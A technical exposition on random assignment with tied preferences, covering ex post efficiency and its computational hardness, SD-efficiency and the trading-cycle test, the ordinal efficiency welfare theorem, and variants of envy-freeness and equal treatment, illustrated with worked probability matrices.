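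The original matrix is not robust either, because any assignment can appear in a decomposition of a matrix with no zeros, and some assignments are inefficient. Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues note that the matrix that gives every agent an equal chance of each object is robust only if all agents have the same ranking. This remains true with ties. If agent i strictly prefers x to y and agent j does not, any assignment that gives y to i and x to j is inefficient, since a swap would help i without hurting j. If all rankings agree, including their ties, every assignment is efficient, because no agent can get an object from a better indifference class unless another gets one from a worse class.

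Robustness leaves the organiser free to choose a decomposition to meet other goals. *A pessimist's approach to one-sided matching* (2021) uses this freedom when some agents may end up with nothing. For every robust matrix, it gives a fast method for finding a lottery in which the number of agents served is always the expected number, rounded up or down. It also notes that probabilistic serial always gives a robust matrix. However, Ramezanian and Feizi (2022), in *Robust ex-post Pareto efficiency and fairness in random assignments*, prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee robustness while giving agents with identical rankings identical chances.

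### How hard the test is

Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given matrix is ex post efficient is NP-complete. Every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, but no fast method can find the answer in all cases unless P = NP.

A matrix is ex post efficient exactly when it is a weighted average of efficient deterministic assignments, so a list of such assignments and their weights proves that it is. The list can always be kept short. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points. An n × n matrix has n² entries, so n² + 1 assignments always suffice, which is 10,001 for 100 agents. A checker verifies that the weighted assignments add up to the matrix and tests each assignment for trading cycles.

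Finding the decomposition is the difficult part. The proof translates a logical formula, made of clauses with three alternatives each, into an assignment problem. Each variable becomes a pair of agents, and a fair coin decides which of them gets a "plus" object and which gets a "minus" object, so each outcome sets the variable to true or false. The agents' rankings make two copies of a variable with different values create a trading cycle. A clause whose three alternatives are all false also creates one when a certain control agent holds her plus object. The matrix then has an efficient decomposition exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. Every positive entry is 1/2, so the problem is already hard when each agent faces an even chance between two objects. As in the example from Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, the difficulty lies in correlating the coins, since m coins have 2^m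 joint results.

This difficulty arises even without ties, because the proof uses only strict rankings. Strict rankings are a special case of weak orders, so the test is at least as hard when ties are allowed. It remains in NP, because the check for trading cycles still works. Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues add that finding an efficient decomposition is hard even when one is guaranteed to exist.

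Ties do change the complexity of a related problem, where the objects also rank the agents and each outcome must be stable, meaning that no agent and object would both prefer each other to what they have. Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Stability under Two-Sided Matching*, show that testing whether a matrix is a lottery over stable outcomes is easy when both sides rank strictly and NP-complete when one side may report ties. They call the efficiency test coNP-complete in passing, but the 2014 theorem is that it is NP-complete, as Li, He and Li (2026) correctly report in *Envy-Free Decompositions of Random Assignments*.

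For robust ex post efficiency, a "no" answer has a short proof, which is one inefficient assignment that gives each agent an object they have a positive probability of receiving under the random assignment. Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues give a fast test for strict rankings when the number of different rankings is fixed, but leave the general case open. With strict rankings, a trading cycle needs at most one agent with each ranking, so the test can try all the short cycles and check whether the remaining agents can be matched to the remaining objects.

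These results matter to an organiser who must reproduce a given matrix exactly, such as one that records an existing time-sharing agreement. An organiser who may improve on the matrix can simply draw from any decomposition and then carry out trading cycles until none remain. Each cycle moves someone up at least one class and nobody down, so the process ends after at most n(n − 1) cycles. Every agent's new lottery dominates her old one, since she does at least as well after every draw.

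The choice of cycles can introduce unfairness, however. Suppose agent 1 is indifferent among all three objects and holds a, while agents 2 and 3 both rank a > b > c. Agent 2 holds b and agent 3 holds c. Agent 1 can pass a to either of them. If the software searches for cycles in order of agent number, agent 2 always gets a, so the organiser should pick the order at random.

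## SD-efficiency and the trading-cycle test

Ex post efficiency rules out gains from trade after the draw, but agents may still gain by trading their chances before it. One example is the previous section's coin toss for four agents with strict rankings, in the version that chooses between two efficient assignments. Agents 1 and 2 report a > b > c > d, and agents 3 and 4 report b > a > d > c.

| | Heads | Tails |
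|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | c |
| Agent 2 | b | d |
| Agent 3 | d | b |
| Agent 4 | c | a |

Before the coin toss, agent 2 has an even chance of b or d, and agent 4 has an even chance of a or c. Agent 2 prefers agent 4's lottery whatever her utilities are, because she ranks a above b and c above d. Agent 4 prefers agent 2's lottery, because she ranks b above a and d above c. Both therefore gain by exchanging lotteries at that point. Once the coin has landed, one of them will refuse to trade, since agent 2 would have to give up b for c on heads and agent 4 would have to give up a for d on tails.

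Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced SD-efficiency, which they called ordinal efficiency, and it rules out such lotteries. One random assignment dominates another if every agent's lottery under the first dominates her lottery under the second, by her own ranking, and the dominance is strict for at least one agent. A random assignment is SD-efficient if no other random assignment dominates it.

The comparison uses only the totals Fk, which are sums of class totals. Two welfare-equivalent assignments are therefore either both SD-efficient or both not, which is not true of ex post efficiency. In the previous section's example, where all four agents were indifferent between c and d, one matrix was ex post efficient and a welfare-equivalent one was not. Neither is SD-efficient, because in both agent 2 can trade a 1/2 chance of b for agent 4's 1/2 chance of a.

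For deterministic assignments, SD-efficiency is the same as Pareto efficiency. Suppose a lottery dominates a deterministic assignment that gives agent i an object from her class Ek. Then Fk is also 1 for her in the lottery, so every outcome gives her an object from Ek or better. Some agent strictly gains, so at least one outcome gives her a strictly better object, and that outcome Pareto-dominates the original assignment.

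### What random serial dictatorship leaves on the table

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's best-known example uses the same four agents. The agents' chances under random serial dictatorship, stated in the previous section, follow from the order in which they choose. The first two to choose always take a and b, and the last two take c and d. Agent 1 gets a if she chooses first, or second behind agent 3 or 4, which has probability 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. She gets b only if she chooses second behind agent 2, with probability 1/12. By the same reasoning for the last two places, she gets c with probability 5/12 and d with probability 1/12. Agent 2 has the same chances as agent 1, and agents 3 and 4 have those chances with a and b swapped and c and d swapped.

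If agents 1 and 2 instead share a and c equally, and agents 3 and 4 share b and d equally, each agent's chances change as follows, listed from her first choice to her last.

| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | 4th choice | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| Equal sharing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

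Equal sharing strictly stochastically dominates random serial dictatorship for all four agents. Each agent trades a 1/12 chance of her second choice for the same chance of her first, and a 1/12 chance of her last choice for the same chance of her third. Random serial dictatorship is therefore not SD-efficient here, although it is ex post efficient.

### Between ex post and ex ante efficiency

SD-efficiency implies ex post efficiency. If some decomposition of a random assignment puts weight w on an inefficient assignment, moving that weight to an assignment that Pareto-dominates it lowers no agent's totals Fk and raises at least one agent's total by w, so the new random assignment dominates the old one. Every decomposition of an SD-efficient assignment therefore contains only efficient assignments, which is the robust ex post efficiency of the previous section.

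Even robust ex post efficiency does not guarantee SD-efficiency. Suppose agents 1 and 2 report a > b > c > d, agents 3 and 4 report b > a > c > d, and the college uses this matrix.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The matrix has only one decomposition. If agent 1 gets d, agents 2, 3 and 4 must get c, a and b, respectively, the same result as when the agents choose in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. If agent 3 gets d, agents 1, 2 and 4 must get b, a and c, respectively, the same result as when they choose in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Both outcomes are efficient. Yet agent 1 could trade her 1/2 chance of b for agent 3's 1/2 chance of a, and both would gain. Checking each outcome separately cannot reveal this trade because agent 1 never holds b in the same outcome in which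 agent 3 holds a.

Ex ante efficiency is stronger than SD-efficiency and requires numerical utilities. A random assignment is ex ante efficient for a given set of utilities if no other assignment gives every agent at least as much expected utility and some agent more. An assignment that is ex ante efficient for some utilities that respect the rankings is also SD-efficient, because any assignment that dominated it would give every agent at least as much expected utility, and some agent more, under all such utilities. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) uses "ex-ante efficiency" to mean SD-efficiency.

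Bogomolnaia and Moulin conjectured the converse, that every SD-efficient assignment is ex ante efficient for at least one set of utilities consistent with the rankings. McLennan proved it in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem* (2002). The result is known as the ordinal efficiency welfare theorem, and it holds with ties. Athanassoglou, in *Ordinal efficiency under the lens of duality theory* (2010), describes McLennan's version as covering weak orders. Carroll, in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (2010), allows indifference explicitly and derives the theorem from a more general one, in which a planner knows only that each agent's utility function lies in some set. That set must be convex and relatively open, meaning open within the space it spans. The set of utilities consistent with a weak order is convex, and it is open within the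 space of functions that give tied objects equal utility.

The theorem guarantees efficiency for some utilities, which may not be the agents' own. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* gives an example with three agents who all rank a > b > c. Agent 1 gets a or c with probability 1/2 each, and agents 2 and 3 each get a, b and c with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This assignment is SD-efficient. But suppose everyone values a at 1 and c at 0, while agent 1 values b at 0.9 and the other two value it at 0.1. Giving b to agent 1 for certain, and a or c to each of the others with probability 1/2, raises agent 1's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9 and the others' from 0.3 to 0.5.

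An assignment that is efficient for all consistent utilities would avoid this problem, but the paper shows that, with strict rankings, no two agents can then both have positive chances of the same three objects. So when three or more agents have the same ranking, giving them equal chances fails this stricter condition.

### Katta and Sethuraman's test

Katta and Sethuraman test SD-efficiency by looking for cycles among the objects, which avoids comparing an assignment with infinitely many others. Their test extends one that Bogomolnaia and Moulin devised for strict rankings. There is a link a → b if some agent has a positive probability of receiving b and ranks a at least as high as b. The link is strict if some such agent ranks a strictly above b. A random assignment is SD-efficient exactly when no cycle of links contains a strict link.

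Such a cycle makes an assignment inefficient. Let the cycle be a1 → a2 → ... → aR → a1, with a1 → a2 strict. For each link, choose an agent who accounts for it, and for the first link choose one whose preference is strict. Each chosen agent gives up probability t of the object at the end of her link and receives t of the object at its start. Agents and objects each lose and gain equal amounts, so the rows and columns still sum to 1. Let t be the smallest probability that a chosen agent holds of the object she gives up, divided by R. Then no entry becomes negative, even if one agent accounts for several links. Each agent moves probability only to objects she ranks at least as high as those she gives up, and the agent on the first link moves some to a better indifference class, so the new assignment dominates the old one.

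For the other direction, suppose Q dominates P. When an agent moves from P to Q, none of her totals Fk falls, so for every k she gains at least as much probability in her k best classes as she loses there. If we list her losses and her gains separately, each from best to worst, and pair them off in that order, every bit of probability moves to an object at least as good as the one it came from. An agent who strictly gains must have at least one move to a better class, since otherwise her class totals would not have changed.

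Each move from an object b to an object a corresponds to a link a → b, because an agent can lose probability of b only if she held some under P. The columns of P and Q have the same sums, so for every object the total amount moving in equals the total amount moving out. The moves therefore split into closed loops, which can be extracted by repeatedly finding a loop and subtracting its smallest amount from each of its moves until nothing remains. Since this process uses up the strict move, that move belongs to one of the loops, which gives a cycle with a strict link.

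The 2004 draft by Katta and Sethuraman gives a shorter argument that starts with an agent who gains and follows the moves until an object repeats. This is enough with strict rankings, because every link between different objects is a strict preference. With ties, every agent in this loop might be shifting probability between objects they like equally, so the proof needs the full set of loops.

The test is as fast as the one for a single assignment, since a computer again only has to check whether each strict link has a path back to its start. SD-efficiency is much easier to check than ex post efficiency, even though it is the stronger condition, because testing ex post efficiency is NP-complete. If a matrix passes the cycle test, every decomposition of it uses only Pareto-efficient assignments, so an organiser needs to search for such a decomposition only if the matrix fails.

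Links depend only on which entries are positive. If an assignment passes, so does any other with no additional positive entries. But averaging two SD-efficient assignments can add links and create a cycle. For example, the heads and tails assignments above each pass, but their average fails. Echenique and colleagues use the fact that only positive entries matter to show that, for a given set of rankings, every ex post efficient assignment is SD-efficient exactly when the equal lottery over all efficient assignments is.

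Athanassoglou uses a linear program to measure how far an assignment is from SD-efficiency. The program finds the largest total increase in the agents' Fk that is possible without lowering any of them. If the maximum is zero, the assignment is SD-efficient. Otherwise, the solution is an SD-efficient assignment that dominates the original. For random serial dictatorship in the four-agent example, the maximum is 2/3, with each agent gaining 1/12 on F1 and 1/12 on F3. With ties, the program uses one Fk for each indifference class instead of one for each object.

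### Agents who trade without gaining

As with single assignments, ties allow cycles in which some agents take part without gaining. In the running example, agent 1 reports {a,b} > c, agent 2 reports a > b > c and agent 3 reports a > c > b. The matrix from the first section was this:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

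Agent 2 holds b and prefers a, so a → b is a strict link. Agent 1 holds a and likes b equally, so b → a is a non-strict link, and the two links form a cycle. Trading the full 1/2 along this cycle gives the improvement found in the previous section. Agent 1 then gets b for certain, and agent 2 gets a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. Nobody who holds a now ranks anything else as high, so no link leads to a. The remaining links are a → b, a → c and b → c, which form no cycle, so the new assignment is SD-efficient.

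If the software had stored agent 1's ranking as a > b > c, the link b → a would be missing and the original matrix would wrongly pass the test. Arbitrary tie-breaking can also make an SD-efficient matrix fail, just as it can make an efficient single assignment fail.

Aziz and colleagues prove in their 2016 paper on indifferences that if a trading cycle with a strict link exists, there is one in which no agent or object appears twice, so it has at most n agents. A shortest such cycle has no repeats. If an object appeared twice, the cycle would split there into two shorter ones, and one of them would keep the strict link.

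If an agent appears twice in a trading cycle, there is a shorter cycle that also has a strict link. Suppose she gives up x for x' at one point and y for y' at another, and likes x at least as much as y. Then she likes x' at least as much as y, so she could give up y for x' directly, which closes a shorter cycle. If she strictly prefers x' to y, this cycle has a strict link. Otherwise x, x' and y all tie for her, so she could also give up x for y', which closes a second shorter cycle. One of these two cycles must have a strict link because the original cycle did.

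### Building the utilities

The cycle test also gives an elementary proof of the welfare theorem. Athanassoglou notes that Mihai Manea found a constructive proof in 2008 by representing the links with numbers, and a similar idea works with ties. Suppose an assignment P passes the test. Put two objects in the same group if each can be reached from the other along links. Because P passes the test, all links inside a group are weak. Give each object a score equal to the number of links in the longest chain of groups starting from its group. If a → b, then a's score is at least as high as b's, and it is higher if the link is strict.

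For each of an agent's indifference classes, we start with a utility equal to the lowest score among the objects in that class and all better classes. If she holds b under P, every object she ranks at least as high has at least as high a score, so her utility for b equals its score. Her utility for an object she does not hold is at most its score. Some neighbouring classes may have equal utilities, so among the classes in which she holds nothing, we lower the utility of the j-th from the top by j/(n + 1). Scores are whole numbers, and any object she strictly prefers to one she holds has a score at least 1 higher, so these reductions, which are all less than 1, separate the classes without changing their order.

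Since no agent's utility for an object exceeds its price, the agents' total expected utility in any random assignment is at most the sum of all the prices. Under P, each agent receives only objects whose price equals the agent's utility for them, so the total equals this sum. No other assignment can therefore give every agent at least as much expected utility as P does and some agent more.

In the four-agent example, the equal-sharing matrix has links only from a and b to c and d, so the construction gives a and b a price of 1 and c and d a price of 0. Agents 1 and 2 then have utilities of 1, 0.8, 0 and −0.4 for a, b, c and d, and agents 3 and 4 have the same utilities for b, a, d and c, in that order. With these utilities, the matrix has a total utility of 2, the highest possible. Katta and Sethuraman show that varying the agents' eating speeds in extended probabilistic serial produces exactly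 the SD-efficient assignments.

### An efficient assignment that nobody would call fair

SD-efficiency puts no limit on how unequal an assignment may be. The 2016 paper by Aziz and colleagues illustrates the assignment problem with a matrix that, with its objects renamed, looks like this:

| | Report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a > {b,c} | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Agent 2 | b > a > c | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
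| Agent 3 | b > a > c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Agent 3 holds a and prefers b, so b → a. Everyone holds some of c, which gives a → c and b → c. No link leads to b, because only agents 2 and 3 hold it and both like it best. No link leaves c, because nobody who holds a or b ranks c as high. There is no cycle, so the matrix is SD-efficient. Agents 2 and 3 submitted the same ranking, yet agent 2 gets their shared favourite with probability 0.99 while agent 3 gets their last choice with probability 0.98.

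Agent 1's tie between b and c affects the result. If she held some probability of b, she could trade it to agent 3 for c, leaving agent 3 better off and herself no worse off.

### Why three agents are not enough to separate the notions

Aziz and colleagues use their result on short cycles to prove that ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency coincide when there are only three agents. If an assignment is ex post efficient but has a trading cycle, the cycle can be chosen to have two or three distinct agents, each of whom holds her object in at least one of the efficient outcomes.

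Suppose that in a two-agent cycle, agent 1 holds some probability of b and strictly prefers a, while agent 2 holds some probability of a and ranks b at least as high. In an efficient outcome that gives b to agent 1, agent 2 cannot have a, so she has c and agent 3 has a. Agent 3 must strictly prefer a to b, because otherwise swapping with agent 1 would be an improvement. In an efficient outcome that gives a to agent 2, agent 1 cannot have b, so agent 3 has it. Agents 2 and 3 can then swap, which helps agent 3 and does not hurt agent 2, contradicting the assumption that the outcome is efficient.

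In a three-agent cycle over objects a, b and c, agent 1 has a positive probability of receiving c but strictly prefers a, agent 2 has a positive probability of receiving a but ranks b at least as high, and agent 3 has a positive probability of receiving b but ranks c at least as high. Giving them c, a and b respectively is inefficient, because trading around the cycle would make agent 1 better off and neither of the others worse off. In a lottery over efficient outcomes, agent 1 can therefore receive c only when agent 2 receives b and agent 3 receives a. Similarly, agent 2 can receive a only when agent 1 receives b and agent 3 receives c, and agent 3 can receive b only when agent 1 receives a and agent 2 receives c.

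| Efficient outcome needed | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | What efficiency requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 has c | c | b | a | Agent 3 strictly prefers a to c |
| Agent 3 has b | a | c | b | Agent 2 ranks c at least as high as b |
| Agent 2 has a | b | a | c | Agents 2 and 3 must not gain by swapping a and c |

The last requirement contradicts the other two. Agent 3 strictly prefers a to c, and agent 2 weakly prefers c to b and b to a, so the swap helps agent 3 without hurting agent 2.

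The same answer also follows from a result about collective choices in general. Echenique and colleagues find that, with three agents, the two notions agree whenever at most five outcomes are efficient. Three agents and three objects allow six assignments, and all six are efficient only if the agents have identical rankings, including ties. In that case one agent can gain only at another's expense, so every random assignment is SD-efficient.

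The four-agent examples show that ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency generally differ from four agents on, but for some kinds of ties they coincide for any number of agents. In the dichotomous domain, where each agent sorts objects only into acceptable and unacceptable, an efficient assignment always gives acceptable objects to as many agents as possible. Otherwise, some chain of reassignments would satisfy one more agent and keep all the satisfied agents satisfied. If acceptable objects have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, all efficient assignments therefore have the same, maximal total utility. Any lottery over them has the same total, so every ex post efficient assignment is SD-efficient.

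## Envy-freeness and equal treatment when rankings have ties

SD-efficiency allows two students who submitted the same ranking to receive very unequal lotteries, so a fairness condition has to compare students' lotteries. Giving every student a 1/n chance of each object prevents envy because all the lotteries are identical, but it gives up every gain from differences in taste. Envy-freeness allows lotteries to differ as long as no student would prefer another's.

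### Envy through the envying agent's own classes

A random assignment is SD-envy-free if each agent's lottery dominates every other agent's lottery according to her own ranking. If agent i has indifference classes E1, ..., Em, then for every other agent j and every k, agent i's total probability for E1 to Ek must be at least agent j's total for those classes, regardless of agent j's own classes.

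Katta and Sethuraman give a matrix for the running profile that passes this test. Extended probabilistic serial produces it.

| | Report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {a,b} > c | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | a > b > c | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | a > c > b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The next table shows how each agent evaluates all three rows. Agent 1 has two indifference classes, so she compares only F1, while the others compare F1 and F2.

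| Evaluated by | Agent 1's row | Agent 2's row | Agent 3's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 0, 3/4 | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Agent 3 | 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1 |

No number in a line exceeds the agent's own, so no agent envies another. Agents 1 and 2 evaluate the same two lotteries differently because only agent 1 is indifferent between a and b. Both lotteries give a and b a total probability of 3/4, so agent 1 is indifferent between the lotteries. Agent 2 considers the probability of a separately and strictly prefers her own lottery.

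If the software had stored agent 1's report as a > b > c, it would compare her 0 chance of a with agent 2's 1/2 and wrongly find that she strictly envies agent 2. In the SD test, broken ties can cause only false findings of envy, because dominance under a refinement implies dominance under the weak order. In the weak test, described below, they can also hide real envy, because a lottery that an agent strictly prefers may look incomparable to her own once her ties are broken.

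Ties also make envy depend on details that the agents concerned do not care about. In the following matrix, agents 1 and 2 report {a,c} > b and agent 3 reports a > b > c.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Agent 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The matrix is SD-envy-free. If agent 2 gives agent 1 her 1/3 share of a in return for a 1/3 share of c, both are indifferent, so the new matrix is welfare-equivalent to the old one. Both matrices are SD-efficient. But agent 1 now has a 2/3 chance of a, twice agent 3's, and agent 3's lottery no longer dominates agent 1's.

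Unlike SD-efficiency, SD-envy-freeness depends on more than class totals, so a rule that returns a set of welfare-equivalent matrices is SD-envy-free only if every matrix in the set is. Extended probabilistic serial meets this requirement, since Sethuraman and Ye describe its outcome as a whole class of SD-efficient and envy-free assignments. *A characterization of the extended serial correspondence* (Heo and Yılmaz, 2015) uses SD-envy-freeness as one of the conditions that identify this rule in welfare terms.

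### When only the weak version holds

In the running example, random serial dictatorship, adapted to ties, gives the three agents the assignment probabilities (0, 5/6, 1/6), (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/2).

| Evaluated by | Agent 1's row | Agent 2's row | Agent 3's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 0, 5/6 | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Agent 3 | 0, 1/6 | 1/2, 5/6 | 1/2, 1 |

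Agents 1 and 3 envy nobody. Agent 2 is more likely than agent 1 to get a but also more likely to get c, so SD does not rank their lotteries under her preferences. She envies agent 1 exactly when the utility gap between b and c is more than three times the gap between a and b. For example, if her utilities for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0, her expected utility is 6.5 from her own lottery and 7.5 from agent 1's.

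This matrix is not SD-envy-free, but it is weakly SD-envy-free, meaning that no agent's lottery is strictly dominated by another's under the first agent's own ranking. Papers that assume strict rankings often write the weak condition as a formula. For example, *Favoring Eagerness for Remaining Items* (2021) requires that if another agent's lottery dominates yours, the two lotteries are identical. This is too strict when rankings have ties. If two agents are both indifferent between a and b, and one gets a while the other gets b, each lottery dominates the other although they are not identical, so the condition fails even though neither agent envies the other. The formula should instead require that the two lotteries have the same class totals.

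Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, defends weak envy-freeness as a minimum for practical use. An applicant whose lottery is strictly dominated by another's can prove it from the submitted rankings and the assigned chances, without revealing any utilities, and might have grounds for a lawsuit. Nesterov also expects people to become attached to the lottery they receive. In the experiments cited, owners asked about twice what buyers offered for monetary lotteries and about ten times as much for non-consumption goods such as health insurance. None of these experiments covered lotteries over school places, and people seem unlikely to feel much ownership of a list of probabilities.

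Like weak strategyproofness, weak SD-envy-freeness can hold even if an agent prefers one of the alternatives to her own lottery under every utility function. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, compare it with possible envy-freeness, which requires one utility function per agent under which she envies nobody. A linear program can find such utilities or show that none exist. Their example of the difference gives agents several objects each, but one object each is enough:

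| | Report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a > b > c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Agent 2 | a > c > b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | b > a > c | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Neither of the other two lotteries strictly dominates agent 1's, but the average of all three, which gives an equal chance of every object, does. Under any utilities that fit her ranking, she prefers the average to her own lottery, so she must also prefer at least one of the other two.

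In Nesterov's illustration, all three agents rank a > b > c and receive (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Nesterov writes that agent 2 must envy one of the others, but she is indifferent among all three lotteries if her utilities are equally spaced.

### Equal treatment: the same row or the same welfare

Equal treatment of equals applies only to agents who report the same ranking. With strict rankings, it means that these agents have the same probability of receiving each object. With ties, it can mean either that or only that they have the same total probability for each indifference class.

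SD-envy-freeness implies the second reading, that agents with the same ranking have equal class totals. If two such agents do not envy each other, each one's lottery weakly dominates the other's, so all their Fk are equal and so are their class totals. SD-envy-freeness does not imply the first reading, that their rows are identical. If two agents are indifferent between a and b, one can get a for certain and the other b without envy, even though their rows differ.

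Katta and Sethuraman define equal treatment as identical rows and state that envy-freeness implies it, which is false when agents may report ties. The error does not affect their impossibility proof, where they apply the claim to two agents who both report a > b > c. Sethuraman and Ye avoid the problem by requiring equal cumulative totals. Basteck, in *Fair Solutions to the Random Assignment Problem*, requires equal totals for each indifference class and proves that SD-envy-freeness implies this. Basteck allows a tie only if every agent has the same tie, as with several seats at one school, but the proof uses only the ranking that the two agents share.

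An organiser can give identical rows to agents with the same ranking without making anyone worse off. Starting from an SD-envy-free matrix, she replaces each agent's row with the average row of all agents who share that ranking. Columns still sum to 1, and each agent's total probability in each indifference class stays the same. The new matrix is also SD-envy-free, because an agent who envies no member of a group cannot envy the group's average. The college can do this by running its lottery and then shuffling the rooms at random among students who submitted the same ranking. If every outcome was Pareto-efficient before the shuffle, every outcome is still Pareto-efficient afterwards.

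The shuffle makes no difference to students whose ties are genuine. It helps if the form recorded blanks as ties, because two students who left the same rooms blank then have the same chance of getting the one they both actually prefer.

### Agents who agree only at the top

Equal treatment does not constrain two agents whose rankings differ only in their last two places. Nesterov's strong equal treatment of equals does. If two agents' strict rankings agree from the top down to some object, it requires them to have equal probabilities of each object down to that point. The natural version for ties requires agents who share their first k indifference classes to have the same total probability for each of those classes. SD-envy-freeness implies this by the same argument as before. Both matrices for the running profile satisfy it, since agents 2 and 3 share only the class {a} and each get a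 with probability 1/2.

Basteck and Ehlers let agents with strict rankings reject some objects, and they add a condition between the strong and ordinary versions. If two agents rank all the objects identically and their sets of acceptable objects differ by at most one object, they must have equal chances of every object that both accept.

Nesterov's upper envy-freeness is stronger than strong equal treatment and needs more care with ties. For strict rankings, it requires two agents to have the same probability of an object x whenever the same set of objects is at least as good as x for both. In the running profile, agents 1 and 2 both regard exactly a and b as at least as good as b. Applied literally, the condition would require them to have equal chances of b, but the SD-envy-free matrix gives them 3/4 and 1/4. SD-envy-freeness does imply that their total probabilities for {a,b} are equal,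 and in that matrix both are 3/4. Under random serial dictatorship the totals are 5/6 and 2/3, which is why agent 2's lottery fails to dominate agent 1's.

### Comparison with equal division

The equal-division lower bound compares each agent's lottery with a 1/n chance of every object. The strong version requires her lottery to dominate equal division, and the weak version only requires that equal division not strictly dominate her lottery. For an agent with classes E1, ..., Em, the strong version requires Fk, her probability of getting an object in E1 to Ek, to be at least 1/n times the number of objects in those classes. An agent who reports {a,b} > c must therefore get a or b with probability at least 2/3.

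SD-envy-freeness implies the strong bound. Under SD-envy-freeness, agent i's Fk is at least the total probability that any agent, including herself, has for the classes E1 to Ek. Adding these n inequalities shows that n × Fk is at least everybody's combined probability of the objects in those classes, which equals the number of such objects because every column sums to 1. With two agents the converse also holds, as Aziz and colleagues (2013) show, because each agent's total is at least half of what is available exactly when it is at least the other's.

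The converse fails with three agents. For the running profile, the random serial dictatorship matrix meets the strong bound, with equality at agent 2's F2 = 2/3, but is not SD-envy-free.

The bound also permits very uneven gains from trade. In an example from Basteck, four agents start with equal division, and agent 1 takes part in every trade. Her probability of getting one of her two favourite objects rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while each of the others improves on only one Fk. The strong bound holds, but agents 2, 3 and 4 could all do better by pooling their equal shares and trading without her. Basteck proves that SD-envy-freeness does not always prevent such objections by groups.

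### Pairwise comparison and the gaps between the notions

PC-envy-freeness, the version based on pairwise comparison, lies between the strong and weak SD versions. In the random serial dictatorship matrix, a draw from agent 2's row is better for her than a draw from agent 1's with probability 19/36 and worse with probability 10/36, so she does not envy agent 1 by PC. The whole matrix is PC-envy-free.

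Becker and colleagues give a profile of seven agents with strict rankings in which agent 1's lottery under random serial dictatorship is more likely to lose to agent 2's (probability 645/1764) than to beat it (probability 644/1764).

Unlike weak SD-envy-freeness, PC-envy-freeness implies the weak equal-division bound. The PC margin is linear in the other lottery, so an agent who does not PC-prefer any other agent's lottery to her own does not PC-prefer the average of all agents' lotteries to her own. This average is equal division, so equal division cannot strictly dominate her lottery.

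The other implications do not hold. In the table below, each assignment is a list of rows with probabilities in the order a, b, c, and "equal division" means the strong bound.

| Rankings of agents 1, 2, 3 | Rows | PC-envy-free | Weakly SD-envy-free | Equal treatment | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all a > b > c (Nesterov) | (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | yes | yes | no | no |
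| a > b > c, a > c > b, b > a > c | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | no | yes | yes | no |
| a > b > c twice, b > a > c (Basteck) | (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 0, 1) | no | no | yes | no |
| a > b > c twice, c > a > b (Kawase and colleagues) | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), (1/2, 2/5, 1/10), (1/10, 1/5, 7/10) | no | no | no | yes |

In Nesterov's example, all three lotteries are equally good under PC, even though the three agents have the same ranking and very different chances. In the last example, everyone does better than under equal division, but agent 2's lottery strictly dominates agent 1's under the ranking they share.

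### Anonymity

Anonymity is a property of a rule, while the conditions above can be checked on a single matrix. A rule is anonymous if its outcome does not depend on the agents' labels, so two agents who exchange reports also exchange lotteries. If their reports are the same, the exchange changes nothing, so an anonymous rule that returns a single matrix must give them identical rows. Such a rule therefore satisfies the same-row version of equal treatment, even when reports contain ties. Software that breaks ties in order of agent number usually violates anonymity.

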